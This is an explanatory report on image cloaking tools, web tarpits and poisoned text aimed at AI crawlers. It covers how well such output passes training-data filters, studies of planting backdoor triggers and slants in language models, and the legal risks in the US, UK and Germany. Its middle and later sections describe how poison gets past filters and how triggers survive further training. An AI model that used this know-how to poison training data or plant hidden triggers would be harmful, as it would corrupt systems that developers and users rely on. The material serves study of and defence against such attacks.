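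The Glaze team tested the attack and conceded that it had a significant effect on the first version of their tool and some effect on version 2.0. But they argued that the attack also lowers image quality, because it replaces much of a picture with a model's guesses and so removes the artist's own detail along with the cloak, especially in faces and heavily textured work. However, they had first tried their own reconstruction of the attack, and later acknowledged that the original code gave better pictures. The scores that Hönig and colleagues reported also already reflect the loss of quality, since their workers judged quality as well as style. In response to the attack, the team designed version 2.1 to resist it.

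*LightShed*, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, relies on the tools being free to download. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures, compare them before and after, and train software to recognise the traces it leaves. LightShed detected 99.98 percent of Nightshaded pictures, flagged no clean ones and could also remove the poison. In the Nightshade team's tests two years earlier, a filter that checked whether pictures matched their captions caught only 47 percent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean ones.

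Glaze is harder to detect than Nightshade. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LightShed's detector flagged 93.8 percent of Nightshaded pictures but only half of the Glazed ones. Glaze users get less protection from this than the figures suggest, because someone forging one artist's style knows whose pictures he has downloaded and can try to remove the alterations from all of them without a detector. Detection matters to developers with billions of pictures, whom Nightshade targets and Glaze does not.

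Shan told Keegan that if companies detect and filter out Nightshaded pictures, "we also win", because the artist never wanted them in the training set. This is fair if the developer throws the pictures away. One picture is worth very little to a company, so throwing it away may well be cheaper than cleaning it, and Nightshade would then work as an opt-out that is harder to ignore than robots.txt. LightShed weakens the argument, since a developer who can strip out the poison can keep the picture. Either way, the developer pays for a filter rather than a ruined model, so it has much less reason to buy licences.

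*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (February 2026) reports that general image-editing models can strip out protection without first learning each tool's traces from examples, as LightShed had to. In June, *VOID* (2026) presented a new cloak that disrupts the structure of an image instead of its fine texture. It still worked after heavy smoothing that made an older cloak, ACE, useless, and after an attack aimed at cloaks of its type. But its makers ran these tests themselves, as the Chicago team had done for Glaze, and scored them with an automatic measure of picture quality that Shan, Wu and colleagues consider unreliable.

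### Why a better cloak comes too late

Even if VOID performs as well as its makers report, it cannot protect pictures that artists have already published. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which appeared two years before Glaze, explains why. It describes the contest between a person who posts photographs and a company that builds a face-recognition system as a game in rounds. In each round, the person cloaks new photographs with the best tool available and posts them, and the company copies and stores them. The person may switch to a better tool in the next round but cannot change the photographs the company already holds.

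If in round ten the company finds a training method that defeats every tool used up to round six, it can train on only the photographs from the first six rounds. The cloaks on those photographs therefore have to withstand every method that anyone will ever invent. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that cloaks lead to an arms race, since a defender in an arms race can respond to each new weapon.

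Researchers tested Fawkes and a similar cloaking tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary face-recognition system misidentified people who used the cloaks 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. That advantage vanished when the researchers trained a system on examples of cloaked faces. A company could also have just waited, because Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a face-recognition method published the following March that was not designed to resist cloaks.

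Updating Fawkes did not help people who had used the old version. One system misidentified people every time when all their photographs were altered with the new version, but only 6 percent of the time when half were altered with the old one. A single unaltered photograph was also enough to defeat the protection, and most people have at least one online.

Artists are somewhat better placed than people who want to hide their faces. A system trained on photographs of someone at twenty can still recognise them at thirty, but a drawing style may change a lot in ten years. In the Glaze survey, more than 81 percent of artists said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those worried less about theft of their old style. Shan and colleagues also argue that faint remains of a cloak may spoil a forgery, because a forger has to produce a convincing picture, whereas a face-recognition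 system only has to produce the right name. This is plausible, but in tests by Hönig and colleagues the remains seldom spoiled the picture much.

Similarly, Nightshade cannot affect images that developers have already collected, as Shan agreed when Keegan asked. Those images still work for subjects like dogs and handbags, which look much as they did before Nightshade existed. Shan expected that developers would have to resume scraping because a model cannot stay stuck in 2023. That is true for new products, characters and fashions, so developers would have to risk poisoned images for those subjects.

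Our illustrator's pictures were in a training collection before she heard of cloaks, and replacing the ones on her site doesn't remove those copies. According to the Glaze website, the tool does little or nothing to protect styles that the large generators have already learned. It can still hinder a hobbyist who wants to fine-tune a model on her future work, unless he uses her older pictures instead.

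### What partial protection is worth

Hönig and colleagues think a weak cloak can leave an artist worse off than no cloak at all, because she may publish work she would otherwise have held back. The Glaze team reply that anti-virus programs and spam filters are also imperfect but still worth having, and that most artists know their protection will need updating. Neither side offers data on what users of these tools believe.

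Unlike an anti-virus update, which protects the whole computer from then on, an update to Glaze does nothing for a picture that a forger has already saved. A cloaked picture is more like a letter in cipher that an eavesdropper has copied and can keep until somebody breaks the cipher. Even so, a delay may be all that an artist needs, since an illustrator whose style can't be copied for two years has had two years of commissions. But the treatments that Hönig and colleagues used relied on methods that already existed when the cloaks came out, so a forger who made an effort may never have faced any delay.

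Many forgers don't try to get around the cloak, and Glaze gave some protection against them. When the forger took no steps against it, workers preferred the forgery made from unprotected pictures 70 percent of the time. Glaze may therefore be most useful against hobbyists who follow a recipe from a forum and give up when the result looks bad. It protects pictures with flat colours and smooth surfaces less well, so a cartoonist gets less from it than a painter in thick oils, and neither can check how well it works for her.

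How much an artist risks by relying on a weak cloak depends on what she would have done without it. Nearly all the artists in the Glaze survey posted work online, and about half of those expected to post less or take work down because of AI. Misplaced confidence in a cloak could hurt these artists by leading them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The others would have posted anyway, because clients find them online, and for them the only drawbacks of an unreliable cloak are a few minutes' work and some faint marks on the picture.

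Even when a cloak is technically weak, the law might give artists some protection. Shan, Wu and colleagues ask whether removing Glaze would break the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls. If it did, a company would have to think harder than a hobbyist about using software like LightShed. But anyone can view and copy a cloaked picture, and the cloak only limits what they can do with the copy, so a court might well decide that it doesn't control access.

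Nightshade helps the illustrator much less than Glaze does, because her forty pictures are too few to change a large generator by themselves. She gains if enough other artists poison the same subject, or if a developer's filter removes her pictures from the training data, but she will probably never learn whether either has happened.

Artists who want protection that later methods cannot undo can post only low-resolution copies of their work. Clients see less detail, but the full-resolution version stays on the artist's own computer, so forgers cannot save it and wait for a way to remove its protection. More than 80 percent of artists told the Glaze team that they already reduce the resolution of the pictures they post or add watermarks.

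## Do tarpits and poisoned text reach the models?

A crawler can copy any page that a visitor can read, so a site owner who publishes text can't hold back a better version, as an artist can with a full-resolution picture. Some owners therefore send crawlers into a maze of worthless pages, and others give them a spoiled version of the text. Users of these tools disagree about how much of this material ends up in a model. Zhang and colleagues read 43 Reddit threads containing testable claims about the tools. Posters in 11 threads asserted that the output gets past developers' filters, while posters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

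### How a maze holds a crawler

A crawler eventually runs out of new links on an ordinary site, but a tarpit such as Nepenthes keeps generating more. When the crawler requests a page, Nepenthes creates one filled with links to pages that don't exist yet and sends it a little at a time. If the crawler follows one of those links, Nepenthes creates that page in the same way.

The optional babble comes from a Markov generator, a simple program that records how often each word follows another in a body of real writing, then strings words together at similar frequencies. A few words in a row sound natural, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

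Nepenthes only affects crawlers that enter it, whereas Iocaine, a program by Gergely Nagy, receives every request to a website first. It lets ordinary visitors through to the real pages and serves generated pages in response to requests that match a description of a crawler. The generated pages contain little more than a title, strings of words and further links, so they take little computation to produce. But Iocaine has to recognise the crawler, and some scrapers conceal their identity, according to *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026). The tarpit owner among our four cases avoids this problem, because any crawler that enters his maze has ignored his robots.txt.

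Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth traps AI crawlers and helps identify them. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unwelcome AI crawler, it sends the real page with added links that people can't see. These lead to decoy pages that an AI model wrote in advance. At the launch in March 2025, Cloudflare explained that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who may then change its disguise. It also reasoned that no person would follow four links into a maze of generated nonsense, so a visitor who does is almost certainly a program. Cloudflare uses these visits to recognise the same crawler elsewhere.

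Crawlers do get caught in mazes. In 2024, according to 404 Media, OpenAI's crawler made more than three million requests in one day to a joke website of billions of interlinked pages, run by the author of *The Internet for Dummies*. Aaron B, who wrote Nepenthes, counted millions of visits to his own maze. When someone who claimed to run an AI company said that such traps are easy to avoid, Aaron B replied that his logs showed even Google's crawler had been caught.

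The number of visits doesn't show how much the maze burdens the crawler's operator. Zhang and colleagues ran their own crawler against a copy of Iocaine and against an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request turned up more than four new addresses on average, and the crawler still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Only a limit set by the crawler's operator would have ended the visit, so an operator who allows each site a few thousand requests loses only that many. Aaron B concedes that AI companies' crawlers download from large parts of the internet at once, so while one maze occupies part of the system, the rest carries on.

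Tarpits can also strain the owner's server. Aaron B warns in the documentation for Nepenthes that it puts a heavy, continuous load on the processor, especially with the babble switched on, because the maze gives crawlers an endless supply of what they came for. He recommends using it aggressively only to people with "horsepower and bandwidth to burn". Iocaine's bare pages take fewer resources to serve. Cloudflare generates and hosts the Labyrinth's decoys itself and offers the service even to non-paying customers, so the only drawback for the owner is depending on Cloudflare.

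Nagy, who developed Iocaine, told Ars Technica in January 2025 that it had cut bot traffic to his site by about 94 percent. The figure is his own and covers one site over a short period. Aaron B, by contrast, warned that crawlers would keep coming. Both may be right, because some operators probably give up on a site that yields nothing while others never check. For an owner whose complaint is a slow site and a high hosting bill, even half the reduction Nagy reported would make the tarpit worthwhile, whether or not any of its pages ever reached a model.

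### Giving crawlers a different text

Poison Fountain, by contrast, serves its makers' purpose only if its output gets into training data. Its developer runs the feed on his own server. Site owners can hide links to it in their pages, as Futurism describes, or configure their servers to forward requests from recognised crawlers to it. Each request produces a new document of faulty code or prose.

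Most of the prose looks like technical documentation, and some looks like news. One item that Zhang and colleagues collected describes a weather delay at a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The code also looks ordinary at first. In one sample, a program is supposed to save a list if one exists and record a blank otherwise, but the two branches are swapped. Every command is real, so only a reader who follows the logic would notice the error.

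Site owners who forward crawlers to the feed don't control what the crawlers receive. Between February and June 2026 the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, and each took effect on every participating site without the owners doing anything. The project also depends heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in the Reddit community devoted to Poison Fountain. That community produced 59 of the 151 posts about data poisoning that Zhang and colleagues found.

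ShieldFont (Posch, 2026) spoils the owner's own text using *ligatures*, a font feature that displays a sequence of letters as a single shape. Printers' fonts use it to join an f and an i, but a font designer can assign any shape to the sequence. The software replaces about a quarter of the words in a page's underlying file with other words, and the font draws the original words in their place. People therefore see the original article, while a crawler that reads the file gets grammatical sentences that make no sense.

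A crawler can get round this by displaying each page as a browser would and reading the text off the screen, which Posch says makes scraping much more expensive. The browser also needs the font to show the right words, so the owner has to send every visitor, crawlers included, the key to the substitution. The trick therefore works best while few sites use it and no company has bothered to undo it. It also affects people who aren't scraping. Screen readers for blind people read the wrong words aloud, readers who have set their browser to a single font for easier reading see the wrong words, and search engines index them. Posch suggests using ShieldFont only for archived pages or pages that robots.txt already closes to crawlers.

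### From the trap to the training set

Zhang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to trace how far the output of such tools gets towards a model. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. They also generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and 4,000 with Nepenthes' babble generator, half of them based on old books and half on web text. For comparison they took ordinary pages from Common Crawl and ordinary files from the code-hosting site GitHub.

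They first checked whether Poison Fountain's documents are as faulty as its developer intends. Three researchers independently examined 322 of them for commands that don't exist, misused commands, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5 percent of the code samples and 69.6 percent of the prose, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. About a third of the documents were therefore harmless, as far as they could tell. Six language models given the same instructions did much worse. Three of them came close to the right overall share of defective documents, but they flagged many of the wrong ones. None of the six was among the strongest models of its time, so a developer with better models might do better, but checking billions of documents would be expensive.

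Faulty code passed the filters about as easily as ordinary code. The researchers rebuilt the public procedure that produced the training data for StarCoder2, an open code model, and ran the samples through it. The procedure kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of the ordinary files from GitHub. Of the code it kept, 65.2 percent was defective, hardly less than before filtering. The procedure checks for problems such as duplicates, overlong lines and machine-generated files, and none of these checks shows whether a program does the wrong thing.

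The 93.6 percent is the share of Poison Fountain's code that would survive if somebody uploaded it to a public code repository, the type of source StarCoder2's training data came from. At least one other tool already does this automatically, but Poison Fountain sends its code to crawlers that visit websites. Code collected that way would have to get through filters meant for web pages.

For prose, the researchers reproduced three public procedures, those behind the training sets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The shares that survived were as follows.

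| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain appears to do better than the ordinary web in two of the three columns, but mostly because its prose is in English and nearly three quarters of the crawled pages are not. Among the crawled pages that counted as English, FineWeb's procedure kept 33.2 percent and C4's kept 46.8 percent. The poison therefore did worse than real English pages with one procedure and slightly better with the other. DCLM's procedure discards almost everything, including nearly 99 percent of an already filtered sample from FineWeb, so its figure of 0.1 percent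 is not evidence that it detects poison.

The last row shows most clearly that the filters judge how a document looks, so false statements in good prose can pass. A single rule about the form of the text removed almost all the Poison Fountain prose that the filters caught, and it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. DCLM's last filter, a program trained to recognise good pages, rated 42.6 percent of the faulty prose as worth keeping when the researchers applied it directly, against 11.2 percent of real English pages. They also ran three sets of poisoned examples from earlier research through the filters, and these survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of clean versions of the same documents.

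Few pages from Nepenthes and Iocaine survive filtering. Iocaine's pages contain so little apart from titles and links that FineWeb's procedure found no main text in 1,999 out of 2,000. Nepenthes' babble gets further before a later filter rejects it. A homemade tarpit on a blogger's website, which also serves Markov babble, had survival rates of 69.1 percent under FineWeb's procedure and 63.6 percent under C4's. Its text makes no more sense than Nepenthes', but it survives because of its page layout. The low figures for the two well-known tarpits therefore don't apply to all tarpits.

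A document has to be in an archive before it can be filtered. Zhang and colleagues identified eight public addresses where Reddit users said one of these tools was running, and searched Common Crawl's records for the first half of 2026. They found 564 distinct generated documents from three of the addresses: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from the homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five had left none, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because it answered every request with a "too many requests" notice. The total excludes another 4,353 archived documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because the posts the researchers were following didn't mention those sites.

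The tools' developers run all three of the addresses that did show up, so we can't infer much about ordinary owners from the count. The one independent Poison Fountain installation among the eight doesn't appear in Common Crawl. Nepenthes' own site leaves its maze open to crawlers, since its robots.txt excludes only the download directories. Common Crawl says it obeys robots.txt, so it should stay out of a maze like our tarpit owner's. That makes his babble much less likely to end up in a public archive that many developers share.

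One page from the Nepenthes maze is known to have passed from the Common Crawl archive into FineWeb. FineWeb contains Common Crawl material up to June 2025, which is late enough to include Nepenthes but too early for Poison Fountain. The researchers searched two of FineWeb's monthly crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found only that page. It includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it 98.5 percent likely to be English. About one page would be expected, because the researchers' rebuilt procedure kept 3 percent of the maze pages in the archive and the crawl in question held 34 maze pages.

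The filters caught the output of most tarpits but let through the code and some of the prose, so the posters who said this material gets through and those who expected the filters to catch it were each partly right. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so neither group can point to a damaged one. The researchers also had no access to companies' own filtering procedures, which may be stricter than the public ones. For example, a company can run code to see whether it works, or leave out sites named on Reddit as sources of poison.

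### Why a planted trigger is easier than general damage

People who believe that a small amount of poisoned text can affect a model usually cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase, called a *trigger*, appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

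This was surprising because earlier studies had assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data, which becomes impossible to supply as training sets grow. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data. Souly and colleagues found that for planting a trigger, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. The same held when they fine-tuned a finished model, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

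The 564 documents in Common Crawl outnumber these 250, but they are not necessarily enough to poison a model, because the 250 all linked one phrase to one kind of response. The phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the training data counteracted that link, however much clean text there was. Nightshade also benefits from a lack of competing data.

Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the correct examples in the entire training set. If a thousand faulty documents show a certain command sorting a list backwards, and a million good ones show it sorting forwards, the model will mostly learn that it sorts forwards. Each defect in Poison Fountain's text that the three annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents, because the service generates a new text for every request. Developers therefore can't search for known errors,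 but no single error gets the repetition that made the trigger work.

General damage does depend on the share of bad data, according to Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that a share of one model's training text, ε (epsilon), was corrupt. They then compared how well the two predicted clean text. Their measure was *perplexity*, which is higher the more poorly a model predicts what comes next. If P is the perplexity, the damage Δ (delta) is

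Δ(ε) = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1

and in their experiments it followed roughly the rule

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in its training. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. If it is 2, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth.

There is a simple reason to expect the exponent a to be 2. Training moves a model towards the point where its error is lowest, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A small amount of poison pushes the ball away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε. The bowl is almost flat there, so the ball's height, which stands for the error, rises in proportion to the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove this for well-behaved cases, but their actual models didn't fit it. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They suspect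 this is because some of what a model learns comes from rare examples and takes a very long time to learn, so a real model never quite reaches the bottom.

The damage shrinks as the share of poison shrinks, whatever the exact exponent. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the trigger studies do because they wanted to measure overall quality, and they warn that their rule may not hold when the share is tiny. The only known share for any deployed tool is tiny, at one Nepenthes page among 443 million documents. Poison Fountain would have to spread enormously to do measurable general damage.

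Souly and colleagues left open whether a trigger survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with models of up to 4 billion parameters, which they trained into agents that carry out commands on a computer. They planted a trigger for a harmful command in 0.1 percent of the original training data and used only clean data for the further training. In the largest model, one kind of trigger still produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts, and another kind for 10.5 percent. Larger models were more susceptible.

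The same models did normal work as well as the clean one. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one, and they almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. Such a trigger could help a criminal take over other people's computers, but it wouldn't help someone who wants AI products to get worse, because customers would notice nothing. Hu and colleagues and Souly and colleagues treat planted triggers as a security threat, and neither paper is evidence that angry site owners can ruin a model. Zhang and colleagues looked for four kinds of defect in Poison Fountain's output, and triggers were not among them.

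A slant, meaning a tendency to favour one side of a question, falls between a trigger and general damage. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in 0.1 percent of the training text. They measured how often each model rated a statement as more likely with the favoured company's name in it than with its rival's. The poison raised this rate by 19.0 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and by 2.6 points after further training on clean conversations. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 points remained after that training. Less of the slant survived in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their triggers better. The models in both studies are far smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend is certain to continue.

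Many developers now also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two thirds of the slanted claims intact. Tarpit babble would probably not survive in recognisable form, but fluent errors like Poison Fountain's might.

Faulty code is the hardest case to judge. According to *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models tend to reproduce bugs from their training data, even though the data contained more corrected versions than faulty ones overall. The tendency was strongest when the data contained only the faulty version. This suggests that a majority of correct code does not always protect a model. But the study covered accidental bugs that fit common coding habits, which is partly why models pick them up. An error that a generator produces only once may have no effect, or it may make a model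 slightly more error-prone in general. Finding out would require training models on Poison Fountain's output.

If such an effect exists, it will be hard to prove in any particular case. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on flaws in training data and in the code that models write. Training data is one cause of flawed code, along with the design of the model and the wording of the request, and the review lists controlled ways of tracing a flaw to its source as something the field still needs. A programmer who gets a faulty answer from a chatbot therefore can't know whether a poisoned page caused it, and neither can the owner who served the page.

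## Could the person who sets the trap be sued or prosecuted?

By early December 2026, no prosecution, lawsuit or bill aimed at data poisoning or tarpits was publicly known. Some site owners may have received threats in private letters, which would leave no public record. The nearest bill in the US Congress is about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that lawmakers from both parties want federal guidance to help American developers stop foreign rivals from doing this.

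Predicting how a court would treat the tarpit owner, or the owner who forwards crawlers to faulty code, therefore means working from statutes that legislators wrote with viruses and break-ins in mind. An owner could be prosecuted even though there is no evidence that anybody has damaged a model, because American, British and German law can all punish failed attempts.

### Damage under American law

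The hacking cases about scraping concerned access to a computer without authorisation. Neither of our site owners accesses anybody's computer, since the crawler visits their sites. But the same act also covers damage. Section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* punishes anyone who knowingly sends "a program, information, code, or command", or causes someone else to send it, and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, even one abroad. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems.

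Both owners probably cause a transmission. A web server sends information when it answers a request, and an owner who set it up to send crawlers special content knows what they will get. He can point out that the crawler asked for the page, but the clause doesn't require the sender to start the exchange.

It is less clear that a tarpit does damage. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes cases in which courts found damage through sheer volume. One man directed thousands of emails at a single address, and in another case the defendants swarmed a business with calls and emails. Those targets couldn't stop the flood by changing their own behaviour, whereas a crawler can end a tarpit's responses by no longer requesting pages. The tarpit's owner can't easily deny intent, because the tool is meant to waste the crawler's time. A better defence is that a slow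 answer from one site doesn't impair a system that is busy downloading from thousands of others.

The owner who serves faulty code faces more legal risk. If his code made a model write worse programs, that would look like an impairment to the integrity of a program. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that poisoning a model likely breaks this clause, because the poisoner knowingly sends the system code or commands that corrupt the model and so impair its integrity. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Internet trolls taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

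However, they assume that the poisoner uses the developer's service and submits material to it under terms that forbid disruption. A site owner has not agreed to any terms and submits nothing. Someone who uploads faulty code to a public repository falls between the two, because he has accepted the host's terms but has no dealings with the developer that later copies the code.

Calo and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists, think the statute fits such tricks so badly that a court could rule either way. They imagine a start-up that trains a credit-scoring model on pictures of behaviour that internet users send in and rate as risky or cautious. Teenagers send thousands of pictures of skateboarding, all rated cautious, and one of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. One could say that the teenagers planted a hidden flaw in the model,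 or that they followed the start-up's badly designed rules.

For the second view, Calo and colleagues cite a gambler named Kane, who discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court did not treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any security measure. The case helps our owner only a little, since the dispute was about access and Kane wanted the winnings, not a broken machine. In other cases, courts have read the damage clause broadly, especially where public safety was at stake. One court held that a man who jammed a police radio network had made a "transmission". A judge in a case against Time Warner Cable thought that the information sent need not be malicious in itself, so ordinary-looking text could fall under the clause.

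A broad reading would also cover acts that few people regard as crimes. Calo and colleagues ask how a judge who convicts someone for altering a stop sign to fool driverless cars could acquit someone who wears make-up to fool a face-recognition camera. The illustrator's cloaks are closer to the make-up, because she alters only her own pictures. The journalist who planted an invented hot-dog-eating ranking might also be at risk if a developer had trained on his page. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court read the act's access provisions narrowly, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted, partly because a broad reading would have made millions of ordinary computer users criminals. The decision did not concern damage, but it suggests that judges would hesitate to treat misleading web pages as a federal crime.

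If a court accepted the broad reading, the owner's own words could matter a great deal, because the law requires that he intended the damage. Many site owners could say that they only wanted crawlers to go away. That would be harder for someone who joins a project such as Poison Fountain, which has announced its wish to damage AI systems. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, also reports a claim that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies. An employee who slipped poison into an employer's data from inside the company could not argue that a crawler had requested it.

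The act covers attempts and conspiracies, so a prosecutor could charge an owner even if a filter had removed the code. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the offence caused, or would have caused if completed, one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. Calo and colleagues also find the ban on attempts awkward to apply, and ask whether someone who alters a stop sign is attempting to attack every car that passes. One could likewise ask whether someone who poisons a web page is attempting to attack every crawler that visits it.

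### Consent under British law

British law requires less proof of harm. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer with intent to impair the operation of any computer or program or the reliability of any data. Recklessness about causing such an effect is enough, a temporary effect counts, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Computer misuse offences*, explain that a person who acts with that intent or recklessness commits the offence even if nothing is impaired. They also ask how much slower a program must run before a court would call it impaired, which matters for tarpits because they work by slowing crawlers down.

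Both owners might therefore have the required state of mind, and the case would depend on whether the act was unauthorised. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act is unauthorised if the person doing it is not responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is. An owner would say that he only configured his own server, which he is entitled to do. The prosecutor would answer that the act also sent data to the developer's computer, and that the developer never consented to receiving that kind of data.

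The closest British case is *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon*, decided by the High Court in 2006. After an insurance company dismissed David Lennon, then 16, he used a program to bombard it with emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. The judgment gives the number of emails as about five million in one place and half a million in others. A district judge dismissed the charge, brought under an earlier version of section 3, reasoning that the company's servers existed to receive emails and so the company had consented to each one.

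The High Court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone who can receive emails normally consents to people sending them, just as a householder consents to visitors walking up the garden path. But the householder doesn't consent to burglars, or to somebody choking the letter box with rubbish. The judge suggested imagining that Lennon had telephoned Rhodes first to ask her permission. She would have wondered why he bothered to ask about one email on his dismissal, but she would have refused half a million. The court sent the case back to the district judge, and Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew* reports the outcome.

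An owner who serves faulty code would probably fail the test of the imaginary telephone call, since no developer would agree to receive it. Jack also held that the company's consent did not cover emails sent to interrupt its system, and the owner's purpose is to spoil a system. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, distinguished emails that the recipient merely doesn't want from bulk emails that overwhelm the server, and thought that a recipient who doesn't block the first kind may have consented to them. A few faulty files would not overwhelm a server, so the owner has a fair defence on Keene's reasoning. But Keene also mentioned emails that "otherwise harm" the server, and a prosecutor would try to extend that to cover harm to a model.

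Lennon is weaker authority against either owner than it first appears, because nobody at the company had asked for Lennon's emails, whereas the crawler requests every page it gets. The tarpit owner can also answer that he would have started his telephone call by asking the operator to keep its crawler out of that part of the site, as his robots.txt does. An operator who ignored that request can hardly complain that the owner didn't get its consent to what the crawler found there.

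Even if a court held that the developer had not consented, the prosecutor would have to prove that the owner knew this. An owner would not be guilty if they honestly believed that anyone who fetches a page accepts whatever is on it.

### German computer sabotage

Germany's criminal code has two relevant offences. Section 303a punishes anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, alters or makes unusable another person's data, with up to two years in prison. This fits both owners poorly, because they add new pages to what the crawler collects and leave the data already there unchanged. Training on a faulty page does change the numbers inside a model, but the developer makes that change.

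Section 303b, on computer sabotage, fits better. It covers someone who enters or transmits data intending to disadvantage another person, and so seriously disrupts data processing that is substantially important to that person. The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the victim is a business, and attempts are punishable. The owner who serves faulty code transmits data and intends to disadvantage the developer. But he would also have to seriously disrupt the developer's processing, or at least intend to, and one maze or one forum's worth of bad code is unlikely to cause serious disruption.

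In seminar slides from May 2026 that discuss Nightshade, the student Schoettner names both offences but reports finding little written about whether data poisoning is legal. German lawyers have written more about people who defend themselves against computer attacks. A report from ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, examines whether either section covers such defences, including diverting an attack's traffic to a researcher's own server. A defensive act can evidently still fall under these offences, though its purpose may justify it legally.

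### Could the developer sue?

The American statute, section 1030 of the U.S. Code, also lets victims sue for economic damages if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, so a developer wouldn't have to work out how much value its model had lost. It could claim for the time its engineers spent finding the bad pages. If it had to retrain the model, the claim could be very large.

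The developer would first have to prove that this owner's pages caused the problem. It would need records showing that it collected the pages, that they remained after curation, and that they changed the model. The last would be the hardest to prove, because researchers have no established way to trace a faulty answer to a particular page. If the pages came through Common Crawl, the owner would also argue that he sent them to the archive, not to the developer. A planted trigger would be easier to prove, since the same phrase would produce the same odd response every time.

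A claim against the tarpit owner would be simpler to prove but hardly worth bringing. The crawler's operator could count the wasted requests in its own logs, but a few thousand slow downloads cost it almost nothing. Trespass to chattels would not help, because the Hamidi decision limits developers' claims in California as much as site owners' claims.

The owner would also blame the developer for sending a crawler to pages that robots.txt disallowed, or for taking text from strangers without checking whether it was true. This argument has some support in the EU's AI Act, under which makers of high-risk AI systems should take appropriate measures against data poisoning. Calo and colleagues suggest that America's Federal Trade Commission could treat a product that is too easy to trick as unfair to consumers, much as it already treats poor security. But American courts have traditionally not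 allowed someone who did harm on purpose to blame the victim's carelessness. The argument is therefore weaker for an owner who has announced that he wants to break the model than for one who wanted only to keep crawlers out.

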